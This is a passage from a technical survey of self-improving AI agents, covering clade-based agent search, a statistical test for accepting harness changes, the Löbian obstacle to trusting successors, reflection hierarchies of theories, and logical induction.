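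Wang, Piękos and colleagues' own system judges an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 5 of 10 tests and its two offspring pass 4 and 3, while agent B passes 4 and its offspring pass 6 and 7. A scores higher than B, but A's clade has passed 12 of 30 tests and B's has passed 17, so the system is more likely to develop B further. After excluding tests that would have made the comparison circular, the researchers found correlations of 0.778 and 0.626 between this clade-based estimate and the descendants' best results.

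| Result after 800 test runs | Start | Darwin | Huxley |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 SWE-bench tasks | 40.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| Polyglot | 20.3% | 27.1% | 30.5% |
| Processor hours, SWE-bench | – | 1,231 | 517 |
| Processor hours, Polyglot | – | 2,385 | 347 |

The saving in time is more impressive than the difference in scores, which on SWE-bench is two tasks out of 60. In a longer run on all 500 SWE-bench tasks, the success rate rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. Some of that gain may have been specific to those tasks, but the final agent also did better than the original on unseen tasks from a related benchmark (40.1% against 34.8%). With GPT-5, a stronger model, it solved about 57% of that full benchmark. The best human-designed agent with officially checked results solved 56.7%, using a different model.

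Wang, Piękos and colleagues also proved that knowing the expected score of the best agent each clade would eventually contain is enough to make the same decisions as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. The theorem assumes that only the final agent's performance matters, that tests are repeatable, and that proofs use no resources. These assumptions remove much of what made Schmidhuber's problem hard, because his machine has a single lifetime and must use part of it to search for proofs. The theorem also requires the true expected score. The Huxley system only estimates this score from past tests, so the Gödel machine's guarantee does not apply to it.

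### A guarantee for tested changes

A change that fixes some failures may also break things that used to work. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, worked out when the gains are sure to outweigh the losses. A harness is the code, prompts and tools around a fixed language model. Let Z be the current agent's failure rate, and δ the largest average change in performance that the test allows on tasks where the agent has been succeeding. In the worst case, that change is entirely a loss, so the agent is sure to improve only if gains on the tasks it has been failing add more than (1 − Z)δ to its overall average. If the agent fails 40% of the time and δ is 5 percentage points, those gains must add more than 0.6 × 5 = 3 points.

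Their test requires this to hold even after allowing for errors in the estimates. The probability of adopting a change that brings no real gain is then below a known limit, and the guaranteed gains add up over successive changes. This guarantee applies to their test and not to the Darwin or Huxley machines, which they cite as motivation. It requires tasks sampled from the ones that users will bring, and new reference data after each adoption. The Darwin machine reuses benchmark tasks and deliberately keeps some agents that have got worse. A user could still apply the test once, to the final agent that such a search produces.

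The drawback of this guarantee is that the test stops working as the agent approaches perfection. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95% of tasks, δ is again 5 points, and errors in the estimates add up to 1 point. The test can't accept any change once the success rate reaches 100 − 0.95 × 5 − 1 = 94.25%, so it rejects every change to this agent. Cai and colleagues give a second test that can accept improvements at higher success rates, because it measures each candidate's actual losses instead of assuming the worst. But they also proved that, in the worst case, any reliable method needs a number of test runs that grows at least in inverse proportion to the remaining room for improvement.

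Their experiment on DS-1000, a set of data science problems, shows how many promising changes a cautious test can reject. Three methods generated 288 candidate changes, and the test accepted two. In a later audit, about a third of the candidates appeared to meet the experiment's targets of a sufficient gain on failed tasks and limited change elsewhere. The limit on change elsewhere was loose, so meeting the targets did not guarantee an overall gain. For one of the rejected candidates, however, further runs supported an overall gain of at least 5.6 points on the audit tasks. The original test had estimated this candidate's contribution on failed tasks at 14.6 points, well above the required 5, but with only 48 validation tasks it could not rule out a contribution as low as 3.8.

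## Can an agent trust a successor that reasons as it does?

A test for improvements judges one proposed change, but an agent that builds a successor also needs grounds to trust everything the successor later decides, including what it builds in turn. The agent usually can't predict those decisions. Deep Blue's programmers expected it to find winning moves but didn't know which ones; if they had, they could have beaten the world chess champion themselves. Vinge's principle, named after the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, holds that an agent must often trust a successor even though it can't predict the successor's particular actions. The agent has to rely on what it knows about how the successor chooses.

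### Agents that act on proofs

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff formalized the problem in their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Their agent has a goal G and a formal theory T, and takes an action b only if T proves "if I take b, then G". One possible action is to build another agent. A set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them would not choose to remove them from its successors. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked whether acting only on proofs in T is such a property.

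Suppose a program controls the gates of a reservoir, and its goal is that the reservoir never overflows. The gates have a default setting that is safe but wastes water. The program departs from it only when T proves that the change is safe. It now has the chance to hand over to a faster program that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. It might reason as follows:

1. The new program changes the gates only if T proves that the change is safe.
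2. If T proves that a change is safe, then it is safe.
3. So every change the new program makes will be safe.

The old program can establish the first line by reading the new program's code. That line is consistent with Vinge's principle because it covers every possible change without specifying which ones the new program will make. T can't prove the second line, although it looks just as harmless because the old program has been acting on T's proofs all along.

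### Löb's theorem

The reason is the theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. If T proves □φ → φ, where □φ again means "T proves φ", then T proves φ. The theorem applies to any theory with a list of axioms that a program can generate and with enough arithmetic to express claims about proofs. Löb's argument needs three facts about such theories:

- Necessitation: if T proves A, then T proves □A, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation.
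- Distribution: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- Positive introspection: T proves □A → □□A.

It also needs a sentence ψ that amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then φ". Such a sentence exists for much the same reason that a program can print its own text. Each line below is a theorem of T:

1. □φ → φ (the assumption)
2. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) (the choice of ψ)
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) (from 2, by necessitation and distribution)
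4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) (from 3, by distribution)
5. □ψ → □□ψ (positive introspection)
6. □ψ → □φ (from 4 and 5)
7. □ψ → φ (from 6 and 1)
8. ψ (from 7 and 2)
9. □ψ (from 8, by necessitation)
10. φ (from 7 and 9)

The proof uses the assumption at line 7 to get from "φ is provable" to φ. If φ is the sentence 0 = 1, the assumption means that T doesn't prove 0 = 1, i.e. that T is consistent. Löb's theorem then becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency.

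### The Löbian obstacle

The reservoir program can approve the handover only if T proves "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe" for every change b that the new program might make. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for changes that it already proves safe. The old program could look for all those proofs in advance, but it would then be doing the new program's job, which would make the handover pointless. This difficulty, called the Löbian obstacle, arises from the seemingly natural safeguard of demanding a proof of safety before every modification.

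Adding the missing principle to T as an axiom would be much worse, because T would then prove that every change is safe, including opening all the gates in a storm. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) describe an agent that takes a suggested action only if T proves it at least as good as a default. If T contained the principle, it would prove that every action is at least as good as the default.

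The obstacle remains even when the new program is identical to the old one. Fallenstein and Soares treat an agent's future self as one more part of the world, so an agent that leaves its code alone is in effect building an exact copy of itself, and it can't justify that either.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which switches to new software only after proving that the switch is worth more than carrying on, runs into this problem twice. It can't approve a replacement that checks proofs in the same theory, T. It also has trouble evaluating the option of carrying on, which means relying on its present proof checker. T can't prove its own consistency, and if T were inconsistent, the checker might accept a proof of anything and happen to approve the best possible software. The machine can't rule this out, so they conclude that it can't prove any switch is strictly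 better than waiting.

### Too much trust

Giving the agent the trust it lacks can make it fail to reach its goal, as the procrastination paradox shows. Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. Each day it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it will be in the same position tomorrow with the same code. It reasons: "If I don't press the button today, then tomorrow I will either press it or have a proof that it will still get pressed later. Either way it gets pressed, so I needn't press it now." The agent does nothing, and the same reasoning applies every day, so nobody ever presses the button.

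The argument works only if the agent may infer "what I prove will be true" from "tomorrow I will have a proof". An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can't make that inference, so it can't justify waiting, and it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. An agent needs enough trust to approve a sensible successor, but not so much that it can leave the work to an endless series of successors.

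### Three generations with shrinking theories

A theory can't prove itself sound, but a stronger theory can do it. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ together with every axiom of the form "if T₀ proves φ, then φ", and build T₂ from T₁ in the same way. Three generations of reservoir program can now work as follows:

| Program | Its theory | Can it approve the next program? |
|---|---|---|
| Grandparent | T₂ | Yes: the parent acts only on proofs in T₁, and T₂ has the axiom that what T₁ proves is true |
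| Parent | T₁ | Yes: the child acts only on proofs in T₀, and T₁ has the axiom that what T₀ proves is true |
| Child | T₀ | No: T₀ has no such axiom for any theory as strong as itself |

The child can still operate the gates, but the grandparent could approve a line of only two successors. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that starts with T₇ and can rewrite itself seven times. Even an agent whose theory covers all of T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on must choose a particular one for its successor, perhaps T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, and after that only finitely many rewrites remain.

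The successors also get worse at mathematics. Goodstein sequences are sequences of whole numbers that typically grow enormous before they fall to zero. Peano arithmetic proves, for each starting number separately, that the sequence reaches zero, but it doesn't prove that all of them do. T₁ does, because it can prove that Peano arithmetic has a proof for every starting number, and it has an axiom that those proofs are correct. A parent that hands over to a child with T₀ gives up this theorem and many others, although the child was meant to be more capable.

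### A line of theories that doesn't run out

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed an infinite sequence of theories in which each proves the next one sound. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) presents a similar construction, credited to Albert Visser. The n-th theory has an axiom that whatever the next theory proves is true, provided that the number n doesn't encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory. For any particular n, ordinary arithmetic can check this condition, so the n-th theory can drop it and prove the next theory sound. But arithmetic can't prove that the condition holds for every n, because that would prove set theory consistent. This limitation prevents Löb's theorem from making the whole sequence inconsistent.

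These theories are consistent, but they prove some false sentences, including the sentence that set theory is inconsistent. This is a concern for an agent that uses such a theory, because it acts on whatever it can prove.

A note from a MIRI workshop in December 2013 repairs this by asking for less. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, replaces "whatever the next theory proves is true" with "the next theory is consistent":

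Tₙ = Peano arithmetic + [if n does not encode a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent]

The proof that T₀ is consistent starts by supposing that ZFC is inconsistent. Then there is a smallest number n that encodes a contradiction in ZFC, so the guard in Tₙ fails and Tₙ adds nothing to Peano arithmetic. Tₙ₋₁ adds only that Peano arithmetic is consistent, Tₙ₋₂ adds only that Tₙ₋₁ is consistent, and so on back to T₀. ZFC proves that all of these theories are consistent, so it proves "if ZFC is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent". Suppose T₀ were inconsistent. ZFC would prove this, because the contradiction can be checked, and would therefore prove its own consistency, which only an inconsistent theory can do. So T₀ is consistent as long as ZFC is. The same holds for the later theories, so their extra axioms are true.

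Knowing that a successor's theory is consistent doesn't tell an agent much, but it is enough for the reservoir. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proved that the reservoir would never overflow, but it overflowed on day 500. In a world that a computer can simulate, a finite calculation verifies the overflow, so Tₙ₊₁ would also prove that it happens. Tₙ₊₁ would then be inconsistent, but Tₙ proves that it is consistent. This argument works for any goal whose failure would show up at some definite time. It doesn't work for the goal of getting a button pressed, because no finite amount of waiting proves that nobody will press it, so these theories don't justify procrastination. The theories also stop getting weaker after some point in the line, as measured by their proof-theoretic ordinals, a standard measure of strength.

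Fallenstein and Soares extended the method to an agent that compares total discounted rewards. Suppose each step's reward lies between 0 and 1 and counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. The default earns 0.5 at every step, for a discounted total of 5. If a new plan earns nothing for the first seven steps, its total can be at most 0.9⁷ × 10, or about 4.78, even if it earns the full reward at every later step. The default's total passes 4.78 after 30 steps. So if "the new plan is at least as good" is false, a finite calculation can show it, just as with an overflow.

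How much trust can an endless line of theories pass on? Results that Łełyk and Walsh bring together give a fairly precise answer for sequences that a program can list. It depends on how many times the goal alternates between "every" and "some":

| Form of the claim | Example | Is there an endless line in which each theory proves that the next is right about all such claims? |
|---|---|---|
| At every time, … | The reservoir never overflows | Yes |
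| For every …, at some time … | Every alarm eventually gets an answer | Yes |
| For every …, there is a time after which always … | Every sensor eventually stops failing for good | No, if the theories really are right about such claims |

The logicians Fedor Pakhomov and James Walsh proved the negative result in the last row. The procrastination paradox gives a short argument for it. In the paradox, agent n presses the button unless Tₙ proves that some later agent will press it. "Some later agent presses" then means that there is a later agent for which no proof of the relevant sentence exists, which is a simple case of the third form. If Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is right about such claims, it also proves that agent n + 1 will either press the button or have a correct proof that a later agent will. Tₙ therefore proves that some later agent presses the button, so agent n doesn't press it. The same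 holds for every n, so no agent presses the button and every theory has proved something false.

Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay showed that, for any sequence of theories like those in the first row, Peano arithmetic can't prove the general statement that every theory proves the next one consistent. Each agent can approve its immediate successor, but proving that this holds for every agent in the sequence requires a stronger theory.

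### One theory with an unknown number in it

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also described an escape called parametric polymorphism, which lets all the generations share a theory. The theory has a symbol κ for some whole number, and no axiom fixes which number it is. With □ now meaning "provable in this theory", the new axioms are:

κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1))

The reservoir program now changes the gates only if it can prove that there will be no overflow for the next κ days. Suppose a handover to a new program takes one day, during which the default setting keeps the reservoir safe. The new program will also make a change only if it can prove κ safe days. If κ is 0, the old program has nothing to prove. If κ is greater than 0, the axiom lets the old program infer κ − 1 safe days after the handover, and the handover day brings the total to κ. The old program can therefore approve a successor that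 uses exactly the same theory and rule.

The axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. They are trivially true when κ is 0. If they are true when κ is n, then everything the theory proves is also true when κ is n, and this is all that the axioms state when κ is n + 1. Someone reasoning from outside the theory can therefore conclude that the reservoir will be safe for any number of days, but the program can't, because it has no proof that κ is even as large as 2. It is also hard to say what κ would mean as part of an agent's beliefs about the world. The device seems to let the program follow a good policy without being able to state why it is good.

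### Giving up one of Löb's conditions

Another approach is to block one of the steps in Löb's proof. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, starts from the logics of knowledge and belief used in game theory and computer science, where □φ means "the agent knows φ" or "the agent believes φ". The standard logic of knowledge, S5, has an axiom that whatever the agent knows is true. It also implies positive introspection, which means that if the agent knows something, it knows that it knows it. If the agent can also reason about sentences that refer to themselves, Löb's proof works, and the agent knows every sentence, true or false. The usual logic of belief, KD45, fails in a similar way because it requires beliefs to be consistent.

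Ahrenbach's remedy is to drop positive introspection. His agent can know something without knowing that it knows it, and it believes something only if its beliefs don't rule out that it knows it. This describes people reasonably well, since they are often unsure whether they know a thing or merely think it. It is less useful for the reservoir program. Positive introspection is a fact about proofs in arithmetic, so a designer can't simply leave it out, and the program would have to act on something other than proofs to avoid it.

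The remedy also seems to fail for knowledge, because of the knower paradox. Let s be the sentence "the agent does not know s". If the agent knew s, then s would be true, and the agent wouldn't know it. So the agent doesn't know s. But this is what s says, so we have proved s. By the rule of necessitation, the agent in Ahrenbach's logic knows everything the logic proves, so it knows s, which is a contradiction. The argument also assumes that whatever is known is true, but it doesn't use positive introspection. Ahrenbach's soundness proof doesn't rule out the contradiction, because his models need not contain a sentence like s. The argument doesn't apply to belief, because beliefs can be false, but for the same reason an agent can't infer "this change is safe" from "my successor believes this change is safe".

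### Chocolate and successors

Two forum posts make more progress by changing what the agent has to prove about its successor. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* (2017) sets up a small model in which a program X is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program Y as its successor, given Y's source code. X is a "winner" if it says yes to chocolate, every successor it accepts says yes too, every successor they accept does the same, and so on. Otherwise, it is a loser. For simplicity, X can find out whether Peano arithmetic proves any given sentence.

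A program can easily win by refusing all successors or by accepting only exact copies of itself. A program that accepts Y when arithmetic proves that Y is a winner also wins, but because of the Löbian obstacle it rejects itself. Suppose instead that a program X follows a more permissive rule and accepts Y if arithmetic proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X accepts itself, since the sentence is trivial when Y is X. For any other Y, call the sentence φ. If arithmetic proves φ, then X accepts Y, so if Y is a loser, X is a loser too, and φ is true. This reasoning can be formalized in arithmetic, so arithmetic proves □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem it proves φ. X therefore accepts every program, even losers such as those that refuse chocolate.

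The rule that works counts how many steps a program takes to lose. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a successor that refuses chocolate, and so on. X accepts chocolate, and it accepts a successor Y if arithmetic proves that, for every n, if X can't lose in n steps then Y can't either. X can't lose in one step. If arithmetic is sound, no successor it accepts can lose in one step either, so X can't lose in two, and so on. X accepts itself and every program that arithmetic proves can never lose. The Löbian trick that made X accept every losing program no longer works. If Y refuses chocolate, it loses in one step and X provably doesn't, so the required statement is false no matter which bad successors X might accept.

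James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) uses the same model but changes the definition of a good program. In the new definition, a program is good if it takes the chocolate and if, for every successor it accepts, there is a proof that the successor is good in this same sense. Payor's program accepts Y whenever its theory proves that Y is good. To accept itself, it needs a proof of this sentence:

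for every Y, if the theory proves that Y is good, then the theory proves that Y is good

This is trivially true, so the program accepts itself. It only has to prove that a proof of its successors' goodness will exist when the time comes, not that they will be good. This result depends on the exact wording of the definition. Suppose we instead called an action acceptable if it is safe *or* if the theory proves it acceptable. Then "if provably acceptable, then acceptable" would follow from the definition, and by Löb's theorem every action would be acceptable.

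Payor calls his result brittle. His program would reject a successor that looks for a proof that a proof of goodness exists, because the theory can't derive "there is a proof" from "it is provable that there is a proof". In both posts, we rely on our own belief that the theory is sound to conclude that every program in the line takes the chocolate. The program can't draw that conclusion about its own successors. The model also simplifies the problem by treating chocolate and successors as separate questions, which an agent that is part of its world, like Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy, may not be able to do.

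### Does the obstacle matter to agents that don't use proofs?

No current AI system chooses actions by searching for proofs, and Fallenstein and Soares agree that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world. They give two reasons for studying it anyway. First, an agent's source code is a mathematical object, so a self-improving system that needed high confidence in some property of its next version would probably use logic to get it. Second, the reasoning that leads to procrastination doesn't depend on proofs, only on an agent having enough confidence in its successor's conclusions. They cite a system by Christiano and colleagues that assigns probabilities to sentences to avoid the Löbian obstacle, but falls into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

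The more often an agent changes itself, the surer it needs to be that each change preserves its goals. If each change has a one-in-a-million chance of ruining those goals, ten changes carry little risk, but among a billion changes, about a thousand would be expected to ruin them. To keep the total risk across a billion changes at 1%, each change could carry a risk of only about one in a hundred billion. Tests on sample tasks fall far short of that level of assurance, but a proof might provide it. The calculation assumes that the risks are independent and that nobody notices and reverses a bad change, so the argument for proof is weaker for systems that people supervise.

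The evidence from the procrastination paradox is also open to question, because the paradox needs an infinite future. If there is a last day, the agent on that day can't leave the button to a successor, and earlier agents can work backwards from there. Discounting has a similar effect. If a press is worth 1 today and 0.9 tomorrow, the agent should press today. The paradox persists only with an unusual goal, under which a later press is worth just as much as an earlier one. But the obstacle remains even without the paradox, since an agent with a deadline still has to justify relying on a successor's reasoning.

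Demski, who has continued to work on tiling, has lost interest in the Löbian approach. He expects results about probabilities to be strong enough, and he finds the solutions they need less suspicious than devices like guarded axioms. He also thinks maximising expected value describes agents better than a rule that requires a safety proof for every action. An agent that maximises expected value can approve a successor that is probably reliable, just as people trust a good doctor without a theorem about her. He would rather prove safety properties of the system as a whole, show that they tile under assumptions as reasonable as possible, and then check what happens when the assumptions are slightly wrong. He still thinks arguments like Löb's may matter for cooperation between agents.

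Demski adds in *Understanding Trust* that a desirable property is unlikely to tile by itself. An argument that an agent will keep some property relies on other facts about the agent, and if those don't persist, the argument fails for the next generation. The reservoir program's caution, for example, would survive a handover only if the new program kept both the rule of acting on proofs and a theory whose proofs were worth acting on. For an agent that uses probabilities instead, the second requirement becomes one about well-founded beliefs. The agent would still need some reason to expect a successor's beliefs, formed by calculations it can't carry out itself, to be better than its own.

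## How can an agent assign probabilities to facts it has not yet computed?

A program that acts only on proofs sorts statements into those it proves within the time allowed and those it doesn't, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes of programs that look for a proof before they cooperate. An agent that relies on a successor's calculations needs finer distinctions, because it has to judge how likely an answer is before anyone has worked it out. Uncertainty about such answers is called logical uncertainty.

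*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes uncertainty about uncomputed facts from ordinary uncertainty with the example of a computer with one input wire and one output wire. We know which program it runs. We may still be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss we didn't see, and thinking won't tell us how the coin landed. If the program instead computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd, we can work out the output without any new observation, given enough time to think.

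Probability theory does not allow for the second case. If A implies B, its laws require B to be at least as probable as A. If the digit is in fact a 7, that follows from arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must be equally certain that the digit is a 7. The same law applies to an agent's predictions of its own behaviour, including what a rewritten version of itself will do. A program's output follows from its code and its input, so an agent that knows both must give the correct output a probability of 1 before running the program.

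### Dutch books

Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defended the laws of probability with what are now called Dutch book arguments. These arguments treat an agent's probability for a sentence as the price at which it will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true. If an agent gives a probability of 60% to rain and 60% to no rain, a bookmaker can sell it both tickets for $1.20. Only one of them pays, so the agent loses 20 cents whether or not it rains. An agent is safe from every combination of bets that guarantees a loss only if its probabilities obey the laws of probability.

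De Finetti's standard is too strict for a reasoner with limited time. Suppose the agent sells, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the 87,653rd digit is a 7. If the digit is a 7, a bookmaker who has calculated it makes a certain profit of 90 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with pointing this out in 1990. Under de Finetti's standard, a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the agent doesn't, so only an agent that knows every logical truth is safe.

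The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the difficulty by 1950. He later gave the name "dynamic probabilities" to estimates made in limited time. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) explains that such estimates cannot obey the standard axioms. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking discussed a weaker law, under which B has to be at least as probable as A only once the agent has proved that A implies B. This law allows the agent to be uncertain about π, but doesn't determine what it should believe before it has a proof. For example, it doesn't settle how much more confident mathematicians should have become in the twin prime conjecture when Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes.

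In 1964 the logician Haim Gaifman set out conditions for the beliefs of an agent with unlimited time to be coherent, including a probability of 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction. He also wanted an agent that sees more and more instances of a true general claim, such as "every x has property F", to approach certainty about the claim. No computable process can approach beliefs that meet both demands, so a theory for real reasoners has to weaken or drop at least one of them.

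### Probabilities that refer to themselves

An agent that reasons about its own future must also assign probabilities to sentences about its own probabilities, and some of these sentences are paradoxical. Let G be a sentence that is true exactly when the agent gives it a probability below 1/2, and suppose the agent always knows its own probabilities exactly. If it gives G a probability below 1/2, it knows that G is true and must give it probability 1. If it gives G a probability of 1/2 or more, it knows that G is false and must give it probability 0. Both cases are contradictory. This is related to the liar paradox, which Alfred Tarski used in 1936 to show that a sufficiently expressive language can't define its own truth.

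In 2013 Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way out that MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. They allowed the agent's knowledge of itself to be very slightly inexact. For all rational numbers a and b, they required:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1

The agent knows each of its probabilities to within any margin, but may not know the exact value. If P(G) were above or below 1/2, the agent would be certain which it was, and the contradiction would return. But P(G) = 1/2 is now consistent, because the agent is sure that P(G) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, and between any closer pair of numbers around 1/2, but not whether it is below 1/2.

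They proved that such an assignment of probabilities exists but did not show how to compute one. *How to express self-referential probability* instead adapts a method that the philosopher Saul Kripke devised for defining truth. This method leaves some probabilities undetermined, so we may be able to say only that a sentence's probability is at least 0 and at most 1. Neither approach gives an agent a way to assign a sensible probability to a claim about a digit of π it has not computed.

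### Prices, traders and exploitation

Garrabrant and colleagues returned to betting, but limited what the bookmaker can do. Each day, their agent sets a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence, and it buys or sells tickets at that price. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover runs. By day n, it might have output every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The agent should anticipate the prover's later output when it sets prices.

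The bookmakers are now programs called traders. On each day n, a trader produces an order to buy and sell tickets, and its running time may grow no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³. The order can depend on all prices through day n, but only continuously, so a tiny change in a price can't make the order jump.

Whether a trader exploits the prices depends on what its cash and tickets are worth in each plausible world. A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence, and it is plausible on day n if it fits the theorems published by then and the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the prices if there is a limit to how much it could ever have lost in any plausible world, but no limit to how much it could have gained.

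Suppose arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but can't prove or refute either one. A trader buys ten tickets on φ at 20 cents each and ten on ψ at 30 cents each, spending $5. After the prover publishes "φ or ψ", at least one set pays out in every plausible world, so the tickets are worth at least $10, although nobody will ever settle which set pays. If the prices stayed the same, the trader could repeat the purchase forever.

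A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no such trader exploits. This relaxes the Dutch book argument in two ways. The bookmaker who won 90 cents on a digit of π no longer shows that the agent is irrational, because exploitation requires unlimited profit. The traders must also be efficient programs, so a bookmaker with far more computing power doesn't count.

### How to set the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a program can compute such prices, by building one from three parts. The first part keeps a trader within a budget of b dollars. It scales down any order that could take the trader's total loss past b dollars in some plausible world, and it stops all of the trader's orders when the budget is gone. If the trader would never have lost b dollars, its orders don't change.

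The second part combines all the traders into one firm. We can list every trader by pairing each program with each possible time limit, where a program that exceeds its limit places no order. The firm runs trader number k with every budget b = 1, 2, 3, …, and multiplies the orders by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. Together, these copies can lose at most $2, which is the sum of b × 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ over every k and b. So if any trader could make unlimited profits, the firm could too, because it gets a fixed share of those profits and loses at most $2 on the rest. Only the first n traders take part on day n, which keeps the calculation finite.

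The third part sets prices at which the firm gains almost nothing. Suppose only the first two traders are interested in a sentence and neither is short of money. At price p, the first orders 0.9 − p tickets and the second orders 0.3 − p, where a negative order is a sale. Adding up the copies with different budgets gives the first trader a weight of 1/2 and the second 1/4, so the firm orders:

1/2 × (0.9 − p) + 1/4 × (0.3 − p) = 0.525 − 0.75p

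At a price of 0.7, the two orders cancel. The first trader buys a tenth of a ticket and the second sells a tenth, so the firm neither wins nor loses, whatever the truth turns out to be. Over time, traders with bad ideas use up their budgets, while those that keep winning can place larger orders and so influence the price more.

With many sentences, the price of one can affect the orders for another, so balancing them one at a time won't work. Garrabrant and colleagues applied Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to a rule that raises the price of any sentence the firm wants to buy and lowers the price of any it wants to sell, keeping prices between 0 and 1. Since orders depend continuously on prices, the theorem guarantees a set of prices that the rule leaves unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only tickets that cost a dollar and sells only tickets that cost nothing, so it can't gain in any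 world. A program can find prices close enough to these by trying one set after another until the firm's possible gain on day n is at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars. The firm's total gain then stays below $1, so it doesn't exploit the prices, and therefore no trader does.

### A far digit of π

Consider an endless list of sentences of the form "the k-th digit of π is a 7." Each sentence is easy to write down, but k grows so fast along the list that no trader can compute the digit in the n-th sentence by day n. Suppose the agent keeps pricing the n-th sentence at 7 cents on day n, and a trader buys these tickets. If the digits look random to all efficient traders, about one in ten will be a 7, so a hundred tickets cost $7 and eventually pay about $10. The trader can limit its risk by waiting for old tickets to pay out or become worthless before it buys many more, and its profit will still grow without limit.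 The price therefore can't keep returning to 7 cents. It can't keep returning to 13 cents either, because another trader could profit in the same way by selling.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that if the digits look random in this sense, the price of the n-th sentence on day n converges to 10 cents as n grows. Each sentence's price later moves to $0 or $1, after the prover has disproved or proved it. But the theorem is about the list as a whole and doesn't fix the price of the sentence about the 87,653rd digit on any particular day.

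If an efficient program can find a pattern in a list of sentences, the prices must come to reflect that pattern. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this. Running the program on input n proves the claim for that input, but may take centuries. Even so, the price on day n of the claim for input n approaches 1 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who would come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

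### A sentence about its own price

The same market can deal with a version of the liar paradox. For each n, let χₙ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day n is below 50 cents. Below that price, the ticket will pay $1, so everyone should buy it; otherwise it will pay nothing, so everyone should sell. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would balance the orders.

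This is why traders' orders must be continuous. A permitted trader might buy ten tickets at 49 cents and sell ten at 51, but its order must change gradually between those prices, so at some price it does nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the price of χₙ on day n converges to 50 cents, ending up so close that no efficient trader can profit from guessing which side it will fall on. If the sentences referred to 80 cents, the price would converge to 80. As in the work of Christiano and colleagues, a small error in self-knowledge removes the paradox, but here a program can compute the probabilities.

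### Beliefs about one's own beliefs

Several theorems describe a logical inductor's beliefs about itself. They hold for lists of sentences that an efficient program can write down, with an error that shrinks to zero. According to the first, the agent knows its current beliefs. If today's price for the n-th sentence is clearly between 60 and 70 cents, the price of "today's price is between 60 and 70 cents" approaches $1. If today's price is clearly outside that range, the price of that statement approaches $0.

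A second theorem rules out predictable changes of mind. Over time, the probability an agent assigns to a statement approaches the probability it expects to assign later, so an agent that expects to give some conjectures a probability of 90% next year already gives them about 90% now. Ordinary probability theory has a similar result about new observations, and this theorem also covers the effects of further thought.

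The theorem that matters most for successors is about trust. Roughly:

P_now(φ, given that P_later(φ) > p) is at least about p

Suppose an agent currently gives a conjecture a probability of 30%. If it learned that it would give the conjecture more than 95% after a thousand more days of thinking, it would raise its present probability to at least about 95%. The exact theorem uses a gradual weighting near the threshold instead of a sharp cut-off, in order to handle paradoxical sentences. For example, if a sentence φ is true exactly when the agent's later probability for it is below 50%, the agent shouldn't defer to a later self that gives φ exactly 50%, because φ would then be false.

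The Löbian obstacle prevents an agent that relies on proofs from reasoning this way. Demski credits Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning, although Armstrong didn't derive a positive result about trust from this. Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem is a positive result, but it covers only the later beliefs of the same pricing process. It doesn't cover a successor that forms its beliefs differently or has different goals.

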